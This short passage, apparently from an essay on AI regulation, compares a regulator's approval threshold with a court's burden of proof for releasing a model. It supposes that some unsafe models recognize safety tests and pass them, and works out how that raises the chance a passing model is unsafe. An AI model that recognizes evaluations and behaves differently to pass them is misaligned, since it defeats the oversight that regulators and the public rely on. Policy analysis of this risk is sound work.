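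The default outcome matters more when the tests are weaker. Suppose half of unsafe models recognize the test, so that a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being unsafe. A regulator who accepts no more than a 2% chance would keep it off the market. But if the government had to prove in court that the model was more likely than not to be unsafe, the same evidence would be insufficient, and the company could release the model. If no unsafe model recognized the test, the chance would be 1.1%, and the model could be released under either system.
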